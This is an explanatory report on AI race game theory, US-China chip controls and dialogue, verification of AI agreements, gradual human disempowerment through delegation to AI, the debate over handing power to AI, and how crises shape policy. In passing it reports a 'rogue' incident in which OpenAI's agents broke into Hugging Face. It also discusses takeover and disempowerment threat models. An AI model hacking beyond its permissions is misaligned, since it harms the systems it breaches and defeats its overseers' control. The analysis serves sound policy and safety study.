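| Level, less predictable race (σ = 0.2) | *C* above 0.76 | *C* above 2.16 |
| Ahead, with an 88% chance of winning | Any *C* | *C* above 1.35 |
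| Behind, with a 12% chance of winning | *C* above 3.56 | *C* above 16.38 |

The level states in the top row are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both race, if a catastrophe is less than 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the ratio is between 1.59 and 8.86, they are in an assurance game, so each will pause if it trusts the other to do so. Above 8.86, each pauses whatever the other does.

A clear lead changes this. When *C* is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses but the follower races, hoping to overtake it. Above 3.56 both pause, and the follower needs no promise from the leader, which would pause anyway. A large lead therefore makes the leader more willing to hold back and the follower less willing.

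One state always wins in the paper's formulas, so σ measures how much luck affects which state wins, although the paper presents it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. The result is therefore better evidence that an unpredictable race encourages restraint than that doubt about the technology does.

The model also assumes that both states agree on *C*, act as single decision makers and stop once one has won. No one has measured *C*, and decisions depend on how leaders see it. The paper argues that concern is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. That evidence comes mostly from Western countries and predates the US government's current position. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence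 until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

### When a greater danger doesn't deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that greater danger does not slow the race. In the model, two states can each deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost *I*, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the first state gets a prize *V*, minus any share *S* that goes to its rival, and if it is unsafe, both states lose *D*.

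Suppose *I* is 10, π is 0.8, *D* is 100 and the loser gets no share. Going first is worth 0.8*V* − 20 − 10, while letting the rival go first is worth −20. The expected catastrophe costs 20 either way, so it cancels out, and a state prefers to go first whenever *V* is above 12.5. But going first is worth more than nothing only when *V* is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because states in it deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. In general, its limits are

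*I*/((1 − 2*S*)π) and (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π).

With a prize of 30, for example, going first is worth −6 and going second −20. If *D* rises to 1,000, these values become −186 and −200, so the state still deploys. The upper limit of the suicide region rises from 37.5 to 262.5. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a larger *D* does discourage a first strike because a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive.

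A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to deploy first. If it thinks its rival's system has only a 0.7 probability of being safe, letting the rival go first is worth −30, and the state prefers to deploy for any prize above 0. Amodei has written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. Chinese officials who thought the same of an American lead would have the same reason to deploy first.

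These results depend on the rival deploying immediately if the state waits. If neither deployed, each would get 0, which is better than −6. Tan leaves this possibility out because the model describes a race already under way. The British army similarly left it out of its plans for a railway to Seistan. If the state instead thinks its rival will deploy with probability *r*, and that otherwise no one will, waiting is worth −20*r*, which is better than −6 when *r* is below 30 per cent. When *D* is 1,000, waiting is better if *r* is below 93 per cent. The size of the danger therefore matters again once the state thinks its rival might wait.

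Tan's model also treats the chance of safety as fixed at the moment of decision, although it assumes elsewhere that more time for research would raise that chance. It differs from the moratorium model largely in whether one state's restraint would reduce the danger or merely let the other state create it.

Tan suggests two remedies, either of which would remove the suicide region in the example. The loser could receive 40 per cent of the prize, or whoever deploys an unsafe system could lose an extra 200, twice *D*. Both are hard to arrange between states, because no authority could collect the penalty and a winner that dominated the world could refuse to share the prize. The second difficulty is Fearon's commitment problem again.

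### Slowing the rival instead of oneself

The US government has tried to slow China's AI development without slowing its own. It introduced export controls on advanced chips in October 2022. In November 2026 the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said they had ordered few because they were trying to build their own chips.

Many rented computing power abroad instead. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The rule of 16 November was meant to stop this. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that the rule requires a US licence for chips going to any data centre that would give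 companies based in China or certain other countries the computing power of more than about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The limit therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model at one site.

Data centres must check who owns their customers, so the rule depends on companies identifying owners who act through intermediaries. Existing operators have 90 days to get a licence, and the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*. Chinese companies seem to have got around earlier controls. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's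 banned Blackwell chips.

In the moratorium model, controls that turned a level race into a clear American lead would make the United States readier to pause but raise China's threshold for joining from 1.59 to 3.56. China can also retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

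Trump has refused to slow American companies down, arguing that China would catch up. Since he calls superintelligence almost completely good, he probably thinks *C* is quite low. That would explain his policy more simply than Tan's model, in which leaders race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off.

The Chinese government has also rejected the calls for pacing, describing them in September as "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook. It objected partly to who was proposing the slowdown, since Amodei's first essay asked for one while warning against a Chinese lead. A government that is behind has reason to suspect that a slowdown proposed by the leading side is meant to preserve the lead.

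### The dialogue that was due by November

The two governments have nevertheless talked about AI more often. In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. At their September summit, Xi and Trump made the dialogue formal and agreed on the incident channel. The next exchange is due in November.

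Just before that summit, Trump wrote that he and China both wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he announced that they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing. According to China's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

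The presidents discussed AI in November, but there appears to be no public record of the AI dialogue itself taking place. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may have counted the summit as the dialogue, or they may have met privately. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry announced that a working group on farm trade had met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Farm trade is an easier subject than AI, as the consultant George Chen pointed out in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

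The incident channel may be the most useful result so far, because each government would want to know whether an attack by an AI agent was an accident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and would probably need technical staff to do so. California already requires large developers to report such incidents, but Congress does not. Bessent has also suggested discussing how to keep cyber and biological weapons away from non-state actors, according to Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. An agreement on that would be easier to keep than one on the speed of AI development, since neither government gains when a terrorist group gets a dangerous model.

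### What one state can check about another

Verification means checking whether an actor keeps its commitment without having to trust that actor. The United States and China could check some promises about AI from a distance, but others would require inspectors or might be impossible to check.

| Commitment | What a rival could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Limit large data centres | Their location and size, from satellite images and power use | Small sites that work together |
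| Limit the number of chips | Sales records and counts by inspectors | Smuggled chips and capacity rented through intermediaries |
| Limit training | How heavily a known site uses its chips, if inspectors have access | What the chips compute, and better algorithms |
| Test models before release | The behaviour of released models | Models that companies or armed forces use internally |
| Keep humans in military decisions | Published doctrine and perhaps exercises | The software in use, and how carefully a person reviews its advice |

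The understanding on military decisions is therefore among the hardest to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much human involvement is enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would satisfy the wording of the understanding but add little judgment.

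Inspections can reveal trade secrets and show a rival which buildings to attack. Tan also expects the effect of monitoring to change over time. While it shows that neither state is close to deploying AGI, both have time to work on safety. If it later shows that one is nearly ready, the other may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing the race. Monitoring is therefore most useful early on, or alongside an agreement that makes losing less harmful. As Fudenberg and Koh found for companies, it must also reveal a breach soon enough for the other side to respond.

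### Where middle powers have leverage

Neither the United States nor China can build frontier AI entirely from domestic supplies. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, factories in Taiwan make most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory they need. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could slow both countries if they acted together, but each depends on the United States or China for trade or protection, so refusing to supply them is risky.

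Countries that host data centres have leverage over rented computing power. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting conditions. The rule needs these countries' cooperation to work well, because local officials can more easily find out who is using a data centre than officials in Washington can. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that Malaysian data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. An international agreement to limit computing power would need the same information.

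The United States can put pressure on these countries in return. The rule lets it use import restrictions or trade blacklists against countries that tolerate evasion, and Trump has said he will not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he does this, host countries will have fewer American data centres to inspect and less to bargain with.

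## How separate choices add up to outcomes no one chose

Companies, agencies and individuals each decide for themselves how much work to give AI systems. Many of them hand over a little more each year, so by default AI keeps taking over more of the world's work. No government has decided how much it should take over, and no institution could decide that for everyone.

Delay favours whoever benefits from the rules already in place. Supporters of a new limit have to agree on its wording, pass it and enforce it, while opponents only have to block one of these steps. A developer that dislikes a bill in Congress gains from every extra year of hearings. A licensing law would reverse this advantage. Developers would need permission to train a model, so delay would stop the training and they would be the ones pressing for a decision.

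Amodei writes that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, have so far asked mainly for measures that keep options open, such as transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs. He concedes that these "are not enough". They may help governments react faster later, but the trend continues until someone uses those options.

### A little more each year

In the OpenAI essay *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, gives his own view that society could reach a bad outcome "even if we made wise decisions at every step along the way". This could happen through drift, in which each company or agency delegates a little more to AI because its rivals do, and those that refuse fall behind.

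*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for companies to keep delegating to AI. AI systems may eventually make faster and better decisions than managers. A company can copy a good system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay taxes on their staff and follow wage and safety rules, few of which have an equivalent for AI.

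Reversing course becomes harder over time. People who expect AI to take over a job stop training for it, and companies stop paying for the training, so skills can disappear before AI has fully replaced them. Companies then depend on AI even more.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company as "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. But a system that writes code doesn't necessarily decide what to build. There is also less evidence of delegation in other industries. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. The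 article describes a broader loss of human influence as a possibility that no one has yet measured.

### From purchasing to strategy

Suppose a furniture maker sells $100 million of furniture a year and makes a profit of $5 million. Its managers let an AI system choose suppliers and negotiate with them, which saves $2 million a year and raises the profit to $7 million. Rivals then do the same, and competition lowers furniture prices until each of them makes $5 million again. A company that still has people do this work has to match the lower prices, so it makes only $3 million.

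Next, the companies delegate hiring, which saves each of them another $1 million. Finally, they delegate strategy, letting AI systems decide what to make, what to charge and where to invest. Because these systems respond to changes in demand within hours, this step is worth $6 million a year. The table shows a company's annual profit, in millions of dollars, once all its rivals have taken each step and prices have fallen.

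| Latest step taken by rivals | Takes every step | Refuses only the latest step | Refuses every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Hiring | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Strategy | 5 | −1 | −4 |

A company can no longer afford to refuse delegation when refusing costs more than its whole profit. In this example, that happens when rivals delegate strategy. Before then, a company that had kept people in charge of both purchasing and hiring would still have been making $2 million. Afterward, even a company that refuses to delegate only strategy loses $1 million a year. Its managers may think delegation is unwise, but they will eventually have to accept it or close.

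The figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If delegating strategy were worth only $4 million, a company could refuse that step and still make $1 million. Customers gain in either case. With the original figures, each company's customers end up paying $9 million a year less for the same furniture, so voters have a reason to welcome every step.

Taking a task back from an AI system can cost a company more than never delegating it. A year after delegating purchasing, the company might rehire its old buyers for $1 million. It would also lose the $2 million saving, so its profit that year would fall from $5 million to $2 million. After ten years, the buyers might have retired, with few people trained to replace them and suppliers dealing only with other AI systems. If rebuilding the department then cost $8 million, the company would lose $5 million that year.

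Managers can also hand over decisions without announcing it. *Types of Handoff to AIs* includes cases where a person is technically in the loop but in practice does whatever the AI recommends.

### Harm without a culprit

None of these furniture makers misused AI, and none of their systems malfunctioned. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that sorting AI's dangers into misuse and accidents leaves out cases like this. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, where someone abused a system or a system failed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed also looking at structural risk, which comes from how a technology changes people's incentives and how competition shapes their use of it. For example, AI that could find a rival's missile submarines might make war more likely even while working as intended.

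Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) extended this reasoning to human extinction. A multipolar failure is a catastrophe that many actors cause together but none causes alone. In Critch's stories, companies automate their management and production and increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that no longer needs people. The web gradually uses up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

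Critch called the competitive pressure behind these stories a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because another company will step in if one drops out, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter which company plays which part. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explains that roles and market structure account for the outcome better than the choices of particular firms. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats this as essentially the same idea as structural risk. Critch's version, though, makes it clearer why reforming a single developer might change very little.

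Kulveit and colleagues explain why people have influence over such processes. People exert some of it deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. They have the rest because economies and governments need them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, so companies mostly have to make what people want and pay people to make it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even autocrats a reason to educate their citizens and keep them reasonably content.

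If AI did most of the work, workers and citizens would both have less influence. A strike achieves little when machines can replace the strikers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have tended to die out along with the communities they ruined, but AI systems could keep spreading them.

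Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people remain prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. Neither result requires a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI system that seeks power, and there may be no obvious moment to intervene. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk with no single defining event, so the power to block dangerous releases would be of limited use against it.

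### Whether people would step in

Shareholders already leave most decisions to managers and usually keep their companies. According to a comment on *Types of Handoff to AIs*, shareholders spend relatively little time on oversight, but society's incentives work strongly against destroying a company. If a board thought the company's AI systems were making bad decisions, it could dismiss the managers who relied on them.

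A legislature, unlike a company's board, can bind every rival at once, for example by requiring all furniture makers to leave strategic decisions to people. In 1847 the British Parliament limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours' work a day, although each mill owner had a reason to run longer shifts.

But the mills needed those workers, and politicians feared unrest among them even though few working people could vote. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this dependence will disappear. They also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so people could lose political protection as they lose economic power. A national law would not stop foreign furniture makers from delegating strategy and selling more cheaply, unless the country also restricted imports.

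Competition can also protect jobs, because a company that removes people from work they do better than AI will lose money. Ball's essay assumes that AI systems outperform even people who use AI, so owners have "a powerful incentive to take their hands off the wheel". In practice, some tasks may go better with people involved for a long time, and some customers will pay extra for a human nurse or teacher. But people in those jobs may have little say over what their company does. Rising wages would not show that people were safe, either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

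A related doubt about Critch's production web is that a company whose AI systems faithfully serve its owners could join the web, produce as efficiently as any other and still pay its profits to shareholders. It is hard to see where such a company would act against them. This is a good answer for shareholders, but less so for people who own no shares or who suffer from what other people's companies do. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that owners could supervise work on such a scale and at such a speed.

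Finally, the argument holds only if coordination fails for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted technological progress. A chip shortage, a public backlash or a sudden disaster could interrupt it. Governments would also have many chances to agree on effective limits. If they had a 10 per cent chance of doing so each year, independently of other years, the chance of no agreement would be 35 per cent after 10 years and 12 per cent after 20.

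The chances of agreement in different years are probably not independent, since the same interests would oppose a limit each time. An agreement also has to come while people can still reverse course. If reversing course became impractical after five years, coordination would have to fail for only those five years, and on the same figures the chance of that is 59 per cent. How quickly human skills and institutions decay therefore matters as much as how quickly AI improves, and the economic argument alone doesn't show how fast either will happen.

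### The dispute over handing power to AI

Ball based his essay on a lecture he gave at Harvard in October 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he accused the AI industry of largely accepting a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said people agreed on this "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", whether or not they thought it good. This belief could help make itself true because, as in the assurance game, a company that would rather keep people in charge may delegate to AI anyway if it is sure its rivals will.

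On 25 November Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios's sources said some employees associated with Amodei agreed that people should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), which reprints Axios's next story, mentions an Anthropic slide from several years ago describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

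Amodei answered the same day that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". In his reply, printed in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he argued that people should not give up self-determination even for a more efficient government. He treated automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, as a separate question on which his view was "mixed". He thought some deployments might have to slow down to protect jobs.

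His rivals had already spoken out against a handover. Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their "agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch". Amodei accused some AI chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

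The Straits Times points out that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. In February he spoke of wanting to hand tasks to AI where lives or safety are at stake. Over a year earlier, in late 2024, he had predicted that AI systems would become "the leaders". The first remark is about particular tasks, so it fits the distinction he now draws. The second fits less well, although he was predicting that AI systems would lead, not recommending it.

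Amodei and his rivals all say they oppose letting AI govern, and he has a point that their products differ little, since all of them sell models that can do more on their own. But his distinction between letting AI do tasks and letting it govern does not answer the argument that the first gradually leads to the second. He wrote that there should not be "any single decision-maker" for the hard cases, and that society, governments, companies and consumers would each settle some of them. The furniture makers delegated strategy through separate decisions of this kind, without any of them having to want the result.

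Some people openly defend handing power to AI. An essay from the research organisation Forethought argues that if people do hand power to AI, it should be to systems that "deeply and carefully philosophize", because other systems might lock in the moral errors of the 21st century. A reader replied in Forethought's newsletter that most people already lack political power and might have more freedom in their own lives under AI rule.

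Others object that the companies have already made the main decision. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a legitimate democratic process "would start with deciding whether to build it in the first place". The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* criticises Ball's own remedy, which it describes as restricting knowledge of advanced AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. It warns that this would give a handful of companies a monopoly and keep power with a small number of humans.

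In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the companies have no better plan than a handover, though they know people don't want one. The only alternative he considers less bad is not building superintelligence. He quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who observed that "no matter what the original goal, organizations converge to bringing it about faster".

Mowshowitz also describes two less drastic proposals. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants the government to receive reports on how far companies have automated AI development, which would at least let officials see the drift. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that people can stay in control by using trustworthy AI systems to watch and contain the others. This would only work if AI progress stayed below some maximum speed, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak does not know a good way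 to set or enforce one.

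## How crises force decisions

When companies hand a little more work to AI each year, a government has no particular day on which it must decide whether to let them, but a crisis creates one. In autumn 2008 the US Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system 13 days after receiving the Treasury's proposal. At the start of December 2026, after years of debate, it had still passed no comprehensive law on AI.

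### What a crisis changes

Legislators and ministers can deal with only a few subjects at a time, so most problems they know about have to wait. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that moves a problem up the queue. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups often responded by trying to widen or contain the debate.

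Producing a law takes more than attention. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that one stream consists of problems competing for attention, another of policies that people inside and outside government have worked out, and the third of political conditions such as the public mood. A subject gets onto the agenda when the three meet, which can happen only while a "policy window" is open, often briefly. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who spend years promoting a proposal and then attach it to a problem that has everyone's attention. Birkland conceded in *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process* that his early models had looked at the events that draw attention to a problem but left out the state of policy and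 politics when those events happened.

Kingdon drew on work by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who argued in 1972 that organisations often have solutions before they have problems to apply them to. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), organisations contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". The measure that passes after a shock may therefore be much older than the shock and have little to do with its cause. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some US officials already wanted to topple the government of Iraq and used the attacks to do it, although the attacks were largely unrelated to Iraq.

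A crisis also leaves less time, so fewer people take part in the decision. Leaders who must act within days can't hold months of hearings, so they rely on the people they can gather at once and on what those people know. In an AI crisis, the group would probably include engineers from the developer whose system caused it, because no one else would understand the system as well. Leaders are also more likely to adopt proposals that someone has already written, since few people can draft and check a complicated law so quickly.

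Finally, doing nothing looks worse than it did before. This gives considerable power to whoever makes the proposal.

### What the proposer gains

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a vote on a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. An agenda setter chooses the proposal, and if voters reject it, they get the fallback outcome. A typical agenda setter is a school superintendent who wants the largest budget voters will approve.

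Suppose policies range from 0 to 10, where a higher number means a stricter rule or a larger budget. The deciding voter, whose support the proposal needs, prefers 5 and likes a policy less the further it is from 5 in either direction. (This example assumes symmetrical preferences, but Romer and Rosenthal's general result does not require them.) If nothing passes, the policy falls back to 2, which is 3 below the voter's ideal, so the voter will accept anything up to 3 above that ideal, or 8. If a crisis moves the fallback to 0, the voter will accept anything up to 10.

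| Fallback | Highest proposal that passes | Distance from the deciding voter's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |

The deciding voter still wants 5 during the crisis, but may end up with 10, which is no better for that voter than 0. The agenda setter gets the whole gain. A crisis helps only an agenda setter who wants more than 8, since one who wanted 7 could have had it without a crisis. The fallback must also be below 5, because no proposal to raise the policy will pass if it is already at or above the deciding voter's ideal.

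The agenda setter's power comes from having no competition. If a rival could offer 9, the first group would have to offer 8, and the offers would keep moving towards 5. A crisis reduces this competition because few groups have a workable proposal ready, which gives an advantage to those that prepared one in advance.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) examines an agenda setter who can make a series of proposals, adapting each to the result of the last vote. When policies can vary in several ways at once, the agenda setter gets their favourite outcome whatever the original fallback was, so control of the agenda would be very valuable even in quiet times. But an emergency often leaves time for only one or two votes, and the fallback then matters more.

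### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and partly melted. Little radiation escaped, but other US utilities realised that one company's accident could turn the public and the government against all their plants. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and presses weak operators to improve. They could draw on the experience of the US Navy, which had run reactors under strict discipline for two decades. INPO's first head was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine.

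Every utility with a nuclear plant joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), without a vote in Congress. But INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

AI developers could set up a similar body after an accident, but the utilities had two advantages. Most had a regional monopoly, so a company that slowed down to fix a safety problem did not lose its customers to a faster rival. INPO also had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

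### The Cuban missile crisis, 1962–63

In October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He kept the discovery secret for six days while a small group of advisers argued over what to do. Many of them favoured an air strike at first, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade. He said that December that he would probably have chosen less prudently if forced to act within the first 24 hours.

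During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the American and Soviet governments took hours to arrive, so the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced the missiles' withdrawal over the radio. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teletype link. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Both ideas predated the crisis. Negotiations on a test ban had begun in 1958 and stalled largely over inspections, because it was hard to tell an underground test from an earthquake at a distance. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, and both countries continued them for decades. The crisis had made the leaders more willing to sign, but they still didn't trust each other, so they banned only the tests that each country could detect on its own.

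### The bank rescues, 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Five days later the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal that would let it spend $700 billion on troubled assets without court review. The House of Representatives rejected a longer version on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 share index fell nearly 9 per cent that day. On 3 October the House passed a revised bill by 263 votes to 171.

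In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, some members had thought the fallback was 2, and the market's reaction led them to think it was closer to 0. That probably explains only part of the change, because the bill's supporters had also added tax breaks and a higher limit on deposit insurance to attract votes.

Treasury staff had written a plan for such an emergency in April, called "Break the Glass". It compared buying bad assets with other options, including buying shares in the banks. The Treasury asked Congress for money to buy bad assets, but legislators under pressure passed a law that gave officials enough discretion to buy bank shares instead. Within two weeks, in mid-October, the Treasury announced that it would put up to $250 billion into bank shares.

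### Sandy Hook, 2012–13

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The main proposal in the US Senate, from the Democrat Joe Manchin and the Republican Pat Toomey, would have required background checks for gun sales online and at gun shows. In polls, about nine in ten Americans supported wider checks. On 17 April 2013 the proposal won 54 votes, six fewer than it needed.

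The deciding voter was the 60th senator. If no bill passed, existing gun law would stay in place, and it was already close to what this senator, or the constituents most likely to vote on the issue, wanted. When the deciding voter wants the existing law, nothing stricter can pass, however shocked the country is. New York and Connecticut both tightened their gun laws within four months of the shooting because the deciding legislators there wanted something stricter than the existing law.

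### Why some shocks change rules and others don't

All four shocks drew enormous attention, and in each case people already had a proposal or a model to work from. Sandy Hook differed because the people whose consent was necessary had little to lose from inaction. In the other three cases, the utilities might have lost their plants, Kennedy and Khrushchev might have had a nuclear war, and members of the House could see their voters' savings shrinking. The senators who blocked the gun bill could keep the existing law at little political risk, and some would have risked their seats by changing it.

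This explanation fits the four cases, but they are too few to establish it. Anyone who left out Sandy Hook and studied only the first three would conclude that a shock and a ready plan are enough to change the rules. Suppose that 20 of 100 shocks changed the rules, and that someone had a plan ready in all 20. Studying only those 20 would make a plan look decisive. But if a plan was also ready for 60 of the 80 shocks that changed nothing, only a quarter of the shocks with a ready plan led to new rules.

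Shocks that change nothing are also harder to find, because people forget them. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, American policymakers barely reacted when attackers used AI to breach nine Mexican government agencies, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The essay suggests that the later incident got their attention partly because OpenAI itself announced it and stressed that it mattered. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists which past warnings led to effective change as an open research question.

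### Powers that outlast the emergency

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that the US government grew during crises and shrank afterwards, but not to its earlier size. In 1943 Congress made employers withhold income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and employers still withhold it. Higgs thought crises also changed what people expected of government, which made the next expansion easier. Governments can also use old emergency laws for new purposes. When President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country in 1933, he relied on a 1917 law about trading with wartime enemies.

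The agenda-setter model explains part of this. Once a proposal of 10 passes, 10 becomes the fallback. After the emergency, the deciding voter would vote to return to 5, but an agenda setter who likes 10 has no reason to propose it. An expiry date can prevent this by restoring the old fallback. The 2008 law, for example, let the Treasury make new rescue commitments for two years at most. Not every emergency power needs an expiry date, since Congress and the president ended most wartime price controls within about two years of the end of the Second World War.

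A government could keep similar powers after an AI emergency. If it gained the authority to direct AI companies during the crisis, it might later use that authority to limit dangerous work or to make those companies build military systems faster.

### Whether a warning shot would slow AI development

In debates about AI, a warning shot is an incident serious enough to alarm people but not so serious that they can no longer respond. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) applied the term to the Hugging Face breach.

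*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that institutions respond to shocks more than to forecasts alone. Americans already knew about Soviet scientific progress before the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, but the launch showed them how important that progress was. By 1959 the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled. This is good evidence that a shock can produce action, but the action was to race harder, which is what people who hope for an AI warning shot want to avoid.

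Formal models also differ on the effect of a crisis. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an incident that alarmed the less worried of two developers could make both willing to pace. In Tan's model, expecting a worse catastrophe does not deter either state from deploying first, but a lower chance that AI is safe deters them somewhat. If the states in the earlier example lowered their estimate of the probability that AI is safe from 0.8 to 0.5, the smallest prize that would tempt them to deploy first would rise from 12.5 to 20. But the incident might also show how powerful AI had become. If that raised their estimate of the prize from 15 to 30, they would still race.

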